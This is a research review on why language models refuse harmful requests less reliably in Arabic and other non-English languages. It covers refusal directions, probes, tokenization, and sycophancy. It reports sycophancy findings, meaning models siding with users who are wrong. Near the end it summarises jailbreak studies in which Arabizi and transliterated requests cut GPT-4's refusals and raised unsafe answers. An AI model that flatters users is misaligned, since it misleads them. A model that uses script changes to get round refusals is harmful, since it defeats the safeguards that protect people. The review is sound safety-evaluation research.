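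Studies probably disagree partly because they read activations at different positions. Zhao and colleagues showed that the same request can look harmful at its last token and harmless a few markers later. A study that reads activations at those markers may find a weak signal in a language where the model recognized the harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, so two studies that use different sets of harmful requests could find different harmfulness directions even in the same model.

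In Sarvam-30B, a probe could identify the language of a request with 99.6% accuracy in layer 1, 40% in layer 11 and 96% in layer 18. Guessing would give 17%. Languages are therefore most alike in the middle of the model, where both studies took their main measurements. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama's 32 layers, so measuring too early or too late can't explain the low figures for African languages.

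The angles that Ifebi and colleagues measured are hard to compare with either result. They found angles of 40 to 65 degrees even for high-resource languages, while a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. Probes tend to exaggerate such differences because, with 770 requests and thousands of numbers in each activation, many different probes can separate harmful from harmless requests equally well. Two probes trained on equivalent data may therefore rely on quite different numbers. Averages are more stable, which may be why languages look more alike in methods based on them.

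Much of what remains is probably due to how well each model knows the languages. Sarvam-30B's developers built it for Indian languages, whereas the general models that Oppong and colleagues tested had probably been trained on very little Twi or Hausa. Their tests also suggest that cultural content is not the main problem. Native speakers rewrote the translated requests to suit local settings, but the signal weakened about equally in the literal and rewritten versions, and the directions for the two had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996.

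Amharic is the closest relative of Arabic in these tests, since both are Semitic. It retained 2% of the English signal on Mistral and had negative values on Llama and Qwen2.5. But Amharic has far less web text than Arabic and uses a different script. Oppong and colleagues report that the models often split Amharic into many fragments and sometimes produced corrupted text. They warn that this may have distorted the activations before any safety step.

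They wanted to compare the African languages with a moderately resourced language in which small models refuse reliably, but say that no such control exists among open models of this size. Arabic looks like a reasonable candidate, since Llama 3.1 8B refused about 94% of harmful Arabic requests in Wang and colleagues' test. Measuring how much of the English refusal signal Arabic retains would show whether it is closer to Hindi on Sarvam-30B or to Hausa on Mistral. Its refusal rate suggests that it is closer to Hindi, but Sarvam-30B was trained unusually extensively in Hindi, so an Arabic-centred model such as ALLaM would be a fairer comparison than Llama.

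### The most direct evidence from Arabic

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Zbib and colleagues computed directions from Arabic requests, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests for each of five models. They then scored 12,077 human-written prompts from AraSafe that they had not used to compute the directions. The AUC was between 0.909 and 0.956, so on every model a randomly chosen harmful Arabic prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 90% of the time.

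They also chose a threshold for each model using separate prompts and counted how many AraSafe prompts scored above it. The table compares these counts with the models' refusals before fine-tuning.

| Model | AUC | Harmful, refused by model | Harmful, above threshold | Harmless, refused by model | Harmless, above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 0.909 | 74.7% | 82.4% | 28.8% | 16.5% |
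| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.955 | 69.9% | 83.3% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.940 | 71.1% | 86.8% | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.951 | 79.6% | 93.5% | 10.6% | 19.5% |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.956 | 86.2% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 27.5% |

On Fanar and Qwen2.5 7B, the threshold caught more harmful prompts than the model refused and flagged fewer harmless ones. On the other three models it flagged more prompts of both kinds, so a fair comparison has to allow for how strict the threshold is. If scores follow bell curves as in the invented example, the two rates together give the distance between the harmful and harmless averages:

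distance = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful prompts flagged) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless prompts flagged)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and converts a proportion to a number of standard deviations. By this measure, the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts better than the replies do on all five models. The distance is 2.5 for the direction and 1.9 for the replies on Qwen2.5 7B, and 1.9 and 1.2 on Fanar. The models' activations contain more information about harm in Arabic than their replies reflect, which suggests that much of the loss happens after a model has recognized the harm.

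The difference may have other causes. Qwen3Guard, the model that labelled the replies as refusals, agreed with human judgements on 90% of the AraSafe replies checked, and its mistakes would make the replies seem worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones than they are. The threshold also follows AraSafe's definition of harm, whereas each developer trained its model to follow its own policy, which may allow some requests that AraSafe counts as harmful. Without the same measurement on English prompts, the AUC figures can't show how much weaker the signal is in Arabic.

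Zbib and colleagues compared forms of Arabic, and their results help distinguish weaker separation from a uniform shift. They gave the models the same 210 harmful and 520 harmless requests in Modern Standard Arabic and in machine-generated Egyptian and Levantine versions. Annotators rated 27 of 30 sampled requests in each dialect as natural or mostly natural. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

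| Model | Harmful, Modern Standard | Harmful, Egyptian | Harmless, Modern Standard | Harmless, Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 93.3% | 88.1% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 73.8% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2% | 71.4% | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 86.7% | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8% | 95.2% | 10.8% | 31.3% |

In Egyptian, all five models refused more harmless requests, and four refused fewer harmful ones. If Egyptian had lowered every score equally, it would have reduced refusals of both kinds. By the same formula, the distance between harmful and harmless requests shrank by 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations in Egyptian and by 0.3 to 0.6 in Levantine. Labelling errors probably don't explain this, since Qwen3Guard was about as accurate on Egyptian replies as on Modern Standard ones, and slightly more accurate on Levantine.

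The models therefore distinguish harmful from harmless requests less well in dialect. ALLaM's refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in Egyptian, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would have missed this problem.

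## How do tokenizers split Arabic text?

Recent tokenizers split ordinary Arabic into about one to two and a half tokens per word, while the original GPT-4's tokenizer needed about four. This splitting happens before the model computes anything, so any loss it causes comes before the losses between recognizing harm and refusing. The size of that loss depends mostly on how well the model's first layers can rebuild words from their tokens.

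### Byte pair encoding and fertility

A small example shows why byte pair encoding leaves rarer words in pieces. Suppose the sample text contains English *the* ten times and *then* six times, and Arabic *ktb* ("he wrote") three times and *wktb* ("and he wrote") twice. Arabic writing normally omits short vowels, so *ktb* stands for the word's three written letters. Byte pair encoding starts with every letter as a separate token.

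| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token | English tokens per word | Arabic tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | t + h | 16 | th | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | th + e | 16 | the | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | the + n | 6 | then | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | k + t | 5 | kt | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | kt + b | 5 | ktb | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | w + ktb | 2 | wktb | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last two columns give fertility. After the fifth merge, each *ktb* is one token and each *wktb* is two (*w* and *ktb*), so Arabic fertility is (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 1.4. A developer who stopped after the third merge would have whole-word tokens for English and single letters for Arabic. This happens because the merges run out before the method reaches the rarer words, not because any rule favours English.

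Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of letters. A Latin letter takes one byte and an Arabic letter takes two, so the tokenizer has to merge two bytes to form even a single Arabic letter.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared how many tokens Qwen3's tokenizer needs for the same content in 111 languages. Odia, spoken in eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English. Hindi needed more than four times as many, although it has far more text online than many Latin-script languages that needed fewer. A language's script predicted how heavily its text was split better than the amount of data available did, so heavily split languages don't always have scarce data.

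Arabic entries are a tiny part of most tokenizer vocabularies. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.9% of the entries in Llama 3.1's vocabulary consist entirely of Arabic characters, compared with 1.4% for Qwen3 and 57.5% for ALLaM.

### Why Arabic words are hard to split

Arabic attaches conjunctions, some prepositions and object pronouns to the neighbouring word. For example, Arabic writes "and they will recognize it" as one ten-letter word, *wasayaʿrifūnahā*. Alqahtani and colleagues compared how different tokenizers split this word. The table gives the pieces in Latin letters, without the short vowels that Arabic omits in writing.

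| Tokenizer | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Llama 1 | Almost all single letters | 11 |
| XLM-R (a multilingual model), Llama 3.1 | wsy + ʿrf + wnhā | 3 |
| A tokenizer designed to follow Arabic grammar | w + s + yʿrf + wn + hā | 5 |

GPT-2's developers trained its tokenizer on English, so its failure on Arabic isn't surprising. The grammar-based split separates "and" (*w*), "will" (*s*), the verb (*yʿrf*), the plural ending (*wn*) and "it" (*hā*). Llama 3.1 uses fewer tokens, and its middle piece is exactly the three consonants that express the idea of knowing. But its first piece joins "and" and "will" to the first letter of the verb. Alqahtani and colleagues therefore question whether fewer tokens always means a better split.

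The English version has five words, so it usually takes at least five tokens, while Llama 3.1 splits the Arabic into three. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, overstates Arabic's disadvantage because an Arabic word often holds more meaning than an English one.

Arabic also builds words by threading vowels and extra letters through a root, usually of three consonants. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the root *k-t-b*, "write", which a pattern turns into *maktūb*, "written". This is spelled *m-k-t-w-b*, with *w* for the long *ū*. A token is an unbroken stretch of text, so any token containing the whole root in this word must also include the *w*. In *yaktubūn*, "they write", spelled *y-k-t-b-w-n*, the root is unbroken. Two words from one root may therefore share no token, and the model has to learn that they are related.

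Omitted vowels add ambiguity, since the same four letters can spell *kātib*, "writer", or *kātaba*, "he corresponded with". Even if a tokenizer has a single token for those letters, the model must work out the word from context.

### Fertility in recent tokenizers

Alakeel and colleagues measured fertility on 292,552 words of Modern Standard Arabic and 128,271 words of Egyptian phone conversation, after removing vowel marks, numbers and punctuation.

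| Tokenizer | Modern Standard Arabic | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 4.01 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| Cohere Command R7B | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 1.23 |

The first row is OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer, which GPT-3.5 also used and which has about 100,000 entries. GPT-4o's has about 200,000. Fanar's tokenizer splits Modern Standard Arabic slightly more than GPT-4o's, so an Arabic focus doesn't guarantee low fertility. All seven tokenizers split the Egyptian text less than the Modern Standard Arabic text, so finer splitting probably doesn't explain the weaker refusals in Egyptian. However, the Egyptian text comes from phone conversations, which probably use shorter and more common words than a typical test request.

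The number of tokens per word depends on the text. For Arabic medical exam questions, *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found 2.42 tokens per word with Llama 3.3 and 2.39 with DeepSeek-V3.2. English translations of the same questions took 1.60 and 1.52. A tokenizer built for Arabic reversed the pattern, using 1.76 tokens per word in Arabic and 2.82 in English, so high token counts come more from the tokenizer's training text than from anything inherent in Arabic.

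The two models had almost identical Arabic fertility, but DeepSeek answered 62.4% of the questions correctly in Arabic and 62.9% in English, while Llama answered 42.1% and 57.6%. Abouzahir and colleagues conclude that tokenization alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

Developers can lower Arabic fertility fairly easily by enlarging the vocabulary. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *TAHAKOM LLM GUIDELINES AND RECIPES*, trained tokenizers on a mixture of Arabic, English, mathematics and code. As the vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 128,000 entries, Arabic fertility fell from 1.37 to 1.10 and English fertility from 1.53 to 1.32. They then trained a small model with each tokenizer, but accuracy on Arabic tests did not consistently rise as the vocabulary grew.

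That null result is weak evidence, because a model that can barely do a task can't show whether a better tokenizer would help. The model had only about 1.2 billion weights, and in a related comparison it scored between 23% and 27% on two of the four tests, where guessing among four options would score 25%. In the same comparison, replacing Llama's standard tokenizer with one trained on text closer to the model's own training data raised scores by zero to three percentage points.

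Alakeel and colleagues also asked whether models do better when their tokenizers cut words at meaningful boundaries. GPT-4's tokenizer found 85% of these boundaries, but only because it cut almost everywhere, and 77% of its cuts were in the wrong place. ALLaM's tokenizer found 5.5% of the boundaries but kept 84% of the meaningful parts whole. They then gave each model a root and a pattern and asked for the resulting word, using both real and invented roots.

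| Model | Correct, real roots | Correct, invented roots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| ALLaM | 66.9% | 20.0% |
| Fanar | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| Cohere Command R7B | 43.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 | 43.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 | 26.2% | 10.0% |

GPT-4 came second even though its input was by far the most fragmented, while ALLaM, whose input was the least fragmented, seems to have relied on memorized words. GPT-4 is also a much stronger model than the small open ones and follows instructions better, and the test may have mainly measured those advantages. Still, the result shows that heavy splitting doesn't prevent a capable model from handling Arabic word structure.

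### What vowel marks do to the pieces

Arabic writers can add marks above or below letters to show short vowels and doubled consonants. They mark 82.6% of the words in a sample of children's books, but only 1.3% of words in news text. Marked spellings are rare in most training text, so byte pair encoding has few merges for them.

Inoue and colleagues compared fertility with all marks removed and with every mark present. They also tested nine models on three sets of Arabic multiple-choice questions, both as originally written, with few marks, and with all marks added by a program.

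| Model | Fertility, no marks | Fertility, full marks | Accuracy, as written | Accuracy, full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1.4 | 4.0 | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | 2.6 | 5.8 | 53.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 5.8 | 58.4% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 6.3 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Fanar 9B | 2.4 | 6.7 | 65.2% | 58.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2.2 | 7.8 | 59.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 60.7% | 57.7% |
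| Jais 13B | 1.9 | 9.3 | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| Jais 2 8B | 1.9 | 10.1 | 56.4% | 50.4% |

Adding full diacritics lowered every model's accuracy, but the models with more tokens per word didn't consistently lose more. Jais 2 had the most tokens per word and lost 6.0 points, while Llama 3.1 lost 12.4 points with little more than half as many. GPT-4o lost less than a point. The program that added the diacritics gets about 89% of words right, so its errors may account for some of the losses.

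Vowel marks can reduce accuracy even in larger models. *When Similar Means Different* (2026) tested models on related Arabic and Hebrew words. Adding vowel marks cut GPT-4o's accuracy at distinguishing the words' meanings by 29.9 points and the newer GPT-5.4's by 45.9 points. The marks changed each model's accuracy at identifying related words by less than two points. *TokSuite* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Persian, which uses the Arabic script and also usually omits the marks. Adding them reduced accuracy by 41% on average, relative to the score without them.

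In some tokenizers, more Arabic training text would not solve the problem. Before byte pair encoding begins, a rule cuts the text into chunks, roughly one per word. Merges can only happen inside a chunk, so there are always at least as many tokens as chunks. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) point out in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that the rule GPT-2 introduced defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, doesn't class vowel marks as letters, so the rule cuts the word at each one. *Kātib*, written with marks for its two vowels, becomes five chunks and therefore at least five tokens.

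Regmi and colleagues showed this with Nepali, which writes most of its vowels as marks. When they raised Nepali's share of a tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%, Nepali fertility changed by only 1.7% under GPT-2's rule, but by 33.9% under a rule that keeps marks with their letters. GPT-2's rule splits Arabic without marks into only 1.08 times as many chunks as the other rule does, but it split one fully marked Arabic sentence into 6.5 times as many.

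The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 use the newer rule, but 63.3% of the 1,345 popular text-generation models that Regmi and colleagues classified still use the old one. The newer rule allows merges across marks, but a tokenizer still needs enough marked text to learn them. GPT-4o's fertility on fully marked Arabic was 6.3, no better than the 5.8 of Llama 3.1, which uses the old rule.

Such rules also separate letters from digits, which affects Arabizi. The greeting *mar7aba* becomes *mar*, *7* and *aba*, so it needs at least three tokens no matter how much Arabizi the training text contains. Vowel marks probably matter less for refusals, because people seldom type them in everyday messages.

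### How models put words back together

If splitting words weakens Arabic refusals, it probably does so when the model's early layers combine the pieces of a word. The activation of the last piece then has to carry the meaning of the whole word to later layers. Researchers call this combining step detokenization, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

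Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how a model combines the pieces of a split word in English. They collected 8,933 words that the tokenizer of Llama 2 7B stores whole, then fed the model each word both whole and cut in two. To measure how well the model combined the pieces, they calculated the cosine similarity between the activations of the last piece and the whole word near the end of the model. In the fifth of cases with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same after the split word as after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

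Where a word is split can matter as much as how many pieces it is split into. When the researchers split "advanced" into *ad* and *vanced*, the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into *advance* and *d*, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* had begun a new word. The second split is closer to English grammar, but its last piece contains only one letter of the word. This may be why splitting at meaningful boundaries did not predict success in the Arabic tests either.

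To find out which parts of the model rebuild words from their pieces, Busigin and Pinter copied activations from successful cases into failed ones. For example, the model rebuilt "poor" well from *po* and *or*, but rebuilt "error" badly from *err* and *or*. When the two words shared their last piece, as these do, copying the output of one attention step in the second layer closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, on average over thousands of pairs, and made the model rebuild the word from the successful case. When the words shared their first piece instead, as in *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the next step in the same layer closed 53%.

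Attention therefore passes information about a word's first piece to its last, and the next step combines the two. This pattern held in twelve models from eight families and in words of up to six pieces, where the middle pieces relayed the information. The models rebuilt words within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. A third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. An Arabic word split into two tokens is therefore the easiest to rebuild, and one split into single letters or written with full vowel marks is considerably harder.

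Rebuilding sometimes appears to fail for ordinary words as well. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that 23% of words with several tokens could never be read from the activation of their last token. The meaning of some of these words may still be present, spread over several tokens, but a later layer that uses only the last token's activation would miss it.

This process doesn't seem to be specific to English. Mehta and colleagues found that models merge word pieces step by step in several of the 14 languages they studied, which included Persian and Amharic but not Arabic. When the tokenizer split the name "Layla" into *L*, *ay* and *la*, the model formed "Lay" in its first layer and the full name by its fifth. The researchers then expanded a model's vocabulary with words it could already rebuild from pieces, using the rebuilt activations to set the new tokens' starting values. In several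 languages with non-Latin scripts, this raised test scores by about 20 points over simpler ways of setting those values, so the activations must have captured much of the words' meaning.

Inoue and colleagues averaged the activations of each Arabic word's pieces and compared the results for the same word with and without vowel marks. In most of the tokenizers, the fully marked and unmarked spellings shared only about a tenth of their pieces. Yet the similarity of their averaged activations rose through the early layers and approached 1 in the middle layers of every open model they tested. Inoue and colleagues don't conclude that the models successfully rebuilt the words from their pieces, because activations in the middle layers tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated words.

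A better test for Arabic would repeat Busigin and Pinter's experiment with words that an Arabic tokenizer stores whole. ALLaM would be a suitable model because its vocabulary has nearly 37,000 purely Arabic entries. The method needs a tokenizer that leaves words fairly intact. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that splitting the text differently barely changed Qwen3 8B's results in languages that its tokenizer already cuts almost to single characters, because there was little left to split.

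The closest evidence for harmful requests is indirect. Ifebi and colleagues trained probes that could detect harm in Arabic requests from the early layers onward in three models, so rebuilding probably succeeds well enough for most requests. But a probe can still do well overall if rebuilding fails for a small share of requests, and those failures could be enough to produce the Arabic gap.

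## Does finer splitting lead to fewer refusals?

In the most direct test so far, Zhang and colleagues found in their MultiJail results that models were no less likely to refuse requests that took more tokens in translation. This is only weak evidence against the tokenization explanation, because the number of tokens in a whole request is a crude measure of how a tokenizer splits the important words.

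### The token-length test in the Stanford study

Zhang and colleagues used Tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, to count each request's tokens in every language, then divided each count by the English one. A request that takes 10 tokens in English and 18 in Arabic has a ratio of 1.8. They compared these ratios with τ, the part of a request's difficulty that is specific to that request in that language. If finer splitting weakens refusals, the requests whose token counts grow most in translation should become the hardest to refuse. The correlation was 0.011 (p = 0.55), so chance would produce one at least that large more than half the time.

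The test had enough data to detect a modest effect. Nine languages and 315 requests give 2,835 pairs, so the margin of error is about 0.04. The τ estimates were also stable, as values from two halves of the data correlated at 0.904.

When each language was tested separately, the correlation was not significant in seven of the nine. Zhang and colleagues don't list the values, so the Arabic correlation is unpublished. With 315 requests, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be significant, so length and difficulty could be weakly linked in Arabic even if it is one of the seven.

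Tiktoken is the wrong tokenizer for most of the models, because only 12 of the 61 configurations are OpenAI models and the other companies use their own tokenizers. Tiktoken also contains several vocabularies, which split Arabic to very different degrees, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify which one they used. These problems could hide a weak effect but probably not a strong one. If the true correlation were 0.2, and Tiktoken's ratios had a correlation of only 0.5 with the models' own ratios, the measured correlation should still have been about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

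A bigger problem is that the ratio measures length, not how particular words are split. The table shows two invented Arabic translations of a request that takes 12 tokens in English.

| Invented translation | Tokens in the whole request | Tokens in the word that makes it harmful | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 20 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Concise | 15 | 4 | 1.25 |

If splitting blurs meaning, models should refuse the concise version less reliably, even though the wordy one has the higher ratio. Much of τ seems to depend on details of individual requests, since language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of its variation. How key words are split could account for some of the rest, but so could culture. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 Chinese, Thai and Bengali requests that had perfect translations and very large gaps. One of the 12 mentioned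 a US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

The test also can't detect a penalty that affects a whole language, because Zhang and colleagues' formula assigns that to γ instead of τ. If splitting weakened every Arabic refusal by the same amount, the correlation with τ would still be zero. This matters because the Arabic gap is mostly a difference between languages as a whole.

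### Unknown tokens in South Asian languages

Some tokenizers replace text they can't represent with a placeholder called an unknown token, which removes the word's meaning. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) checked for this in 12 South Asian languages, including Urdu, which uses a form of the Arabic script. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each language, and the researchers gave them to ten models. A model's replies to the same prompt received the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

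To test whether missing vocabulary caused this, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 of the translated prompts through the tokenizers of two multilingual models, IndicBERT and XLM-R. Neither produced any unknown tokens. But none of the ten tested models uses either tokenizer, and most current chatbots don't have this problem because their tokenizers start from bytes and can break any word into smaller pieces. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri note that the remaining differences lie in how finely the tokenizers split text, with 1.47 tokens per word for XLM-R and 1.33 for IndicBERT.

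The models often refused prompts in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu. Tokenizers tend to split Odia very finely, so if heavy splitting simply prevented refusals, they would be rare in Odia. But many refusals were mistaken. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless Punjabi prompts, and 53.8% of Qwen1.5 7B's replies in Odia were too unclear to classify. The models seem to have had trouble telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which heavy splitting or a shortage of training text could cause.

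### Does fragmentation loosen safety concepts?

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* that splitting could weaken safety training. If a tokenizer breaks the words for a dangerous idea into many pieces, the model may connect them only loosely to the refusals it learned. Their study measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in six open models and 38 languages.

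The models didn't write replies. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, then calculated how likely the model found each:

score = (1/N) × Σ log P(token)

N is the number of tokens in the reply, and P(token) is the probability of each token given the text before it. The model's choice is the reply with the higher score. Mistral 7B chose the agreeing reply 28.0% of the time in high-resource languages, which Shah and colleagues define to include Arabic, and 57.2% of the time in five languages that instruction data barely covers, such as Khmer and Lao. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.1% and 35.2%. The general-purpose models also tended to be more sycophantic in languages with higher fertility.

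Shah and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence, but they did not test the idea, because they never gave a model the same sentence split in different ways. Their comparison with fertility also did not control for how much text each language has. Their results by topic fit the idea poorly too. If splitting loosened safety concepts in particular, the gap between languages should be widest on dangerous topics. But on Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was 19.8 points for topics such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 points for neutral ones such as food and entertainment. On Mistral, it was slightly smaller for dangerous topics than for neutral ones.

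The fertility measure also exaggerates the link. It counts tokens per word and treats a space as the end of a word, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese writers don't normally put spaces between words. A "word" in these languages can be a whole phrase, which greatly inflates fertility in three of the five languages where sycophancy was highest.

Splitting can also change the score directly. Suppose a word has a probability of 1/16. As a single token, it scores log₂(1/16) = −4. If the tokenizer cuts it in two and the second piece is certain to follow the first, the average score per token is (−4 + 0) / 2 = −2. The word is as likely as before, but a reply that contains it now scores higher. Some of the link between fertility and sycophancy could therefore come from averaging the score over more tokens.

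Shah and colleagues also found that language family and script helped predict sycophancy. Adding them to a regression raised the share of variation explained on Llama from 32% to 61%. But 13 of the 38 languages are the only ones in their script, and a regression with a separate term for each script fits those languages perfectly, whatever causes their sycophancy.

### Little text and many pieces go together

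Sarvam-M, an Indian model, was no more sycophantic in the lower-resource languages, most of them Indian, than in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to its training data and its tokenizer, which handles Indian scripts efficiently. But this result doesn't show how much each contributed, because the company chose both with Indian languages in mind.

Nearly every comparison between languages has this problem, because tokenizers split languages with little training text more finely and models also learn those languages less well. Refusals would therefore fall as splitting became finer even if the splitting did no harm.

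Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, found this kind of pattern in 16 African languages. They gave models multiple-choice questions in five subjects and, for ten of the models, compared accuracy with fertility, the number of tokens per word. Accuracy was lower in languages with higher fertility in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The link was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. They warn that fertility is related to the amount of training text and that they did not separate the two.

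Comparing models only in Arabic avoids differences between languages but introduces differences between models. The table combines the fertility that Alakeel and colleagues measured on Modern Standard Arabic with the refusal rates that Zbib and colleagues found on AraSafe before fine-tuning. Separation, calculated from these refusal rates, is the distance between harmful and harmless requests in standard deviations.

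| Model | Tokens per word | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1.24 | 86.2% | 19.4% | 2.0 |
| Fanar 9B | 1.91 | 74.7% | 28.8% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.15 | 79.6% | 10.6% | 2.1 |

ALLaM's tokenizer splits Arabic the least, and ALLaM refused harmful requests most often. But it also refused nearly twice as many harmless requests as Llama, so it was no better at telling the two kinds apart. Fanar was the worst at this, although its tokenizer splits Arabic less than Llama's does. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and these also differ in training data and safety policy.

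### A task where Arabic fragmentation does go with errors

Outside safety, the link between splitting and mistakes in Arabic can be much stronger. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on questions about dates in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. One task gives the time and date in one city and asks what they are in another. They wrote each question in four date formats and scored how badly each tokenizer broke up the dates, from 0 to 1. The score rises when a tokenizer splits a year, loses a separator or uses extra tokens.

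| Task | Correlation in Arabic | Correlation in English |
|---|---|---|
| Date arithmetic | −0.89 | −0.17 |
| Time-zone conversion | −0.54 | −0.15 |
| Order of events | −0.29 | 0.06 |

A negative correlation means that accuracy was lower where dates were more fragmented. A regression on 285,000 answers showed a similar pattern, with a clear effect for Arabic and Hausa together and almost none for English, German and Chinese.

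Bhatia and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and differences between tokenizers don't seem to be the main cause of the differences in accuracy. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS 20B had equally fragmented Arabic dates in the standard calendar (0.39), yet Gemma answered 57.3% of the Arabic questions correctly and GPT-OSS 5.0%. Llama 2 7B had some of the least fragmented dates (0.06) and answered 15.7% correctly. The date format may matter more. One of the Arabic formats used the Islamic calendar, whose dates are probably rarer in training text, so a model may fail on them because its training included few of them.

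A strong effect of splitting on dates also doesn't imply a strong effect on refusals. One misread digit makes a date answer wrong, but a model can misread a word in a harmful request and still recognize the danger from the rest of the sentence.

### What romanised Arabic can and can't show

Romanised Arabic seems a good way to test the tokenization explanation, because it keeps a request's words but changes almost all of its tokens. In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024), Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into Modern Standard Arabic, then converted them into Arabizi and into transliteration, the Latin spelling that language learners use. They sorted the replies of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet by hand. The "advice" column covers replies that warned the user or offered a safe alternative.

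| Model and spelling | Direct refusal | Advice | Translated the request | Misunderstood | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Arabic script | 92.1% | 3.1% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 13.3% | 22.5% | 23.5% | 28.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi | 11.7% | 5.4% | 18.5% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabic script | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, transliteration | 80.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
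| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi | 34.8% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 52.1% | 1.9% |

When requests were transliterated instead of written in Arabic script, GPT-4's direct refusals fell by 79 percentage points, but its unsafe answers rose by only 10 points, from 13 requests to 63. Most of the lost refusals became warnings, translations or confused replies. Refusals also weakened when GPT-4 seemed to understand the request. Excluding translations and misunderstandings, 25% of its replies to transliterated requests were unsafe, compared with 2.6% for Arabic script. At least 14% of Claude's refusals of transliterated requests cited copyright rather than harm.

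In 2026, Ifebi and colleagues found a compliance rate of 84% for romanised Arabic on Aya Expanse 8B, but their method can count confused replies as compliance. The same rule would count about 83% of GPT-4's Arabizi replies from 2024 as compliance, although only 3.5% of all those replies were unsafe. The Aya figure may therefore include many replies in which the model misunderstood the request.

Other languages showed similar jumps. Aya's compliance rate in Korean was 14% in the usual script and 98% when romanised, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 97% in romanised Chinese and 99% in Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that romanising a language with its own script destroys the model's representation of harm before it can trigger a refusal. Their results for Qwen2.5 7B are puzzling, however. Compliance in romanised Russian was 48 points below the English baseline, so the baseline was at least 48%,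 but Wang and colleagues measured 9.6% for the same model in English.

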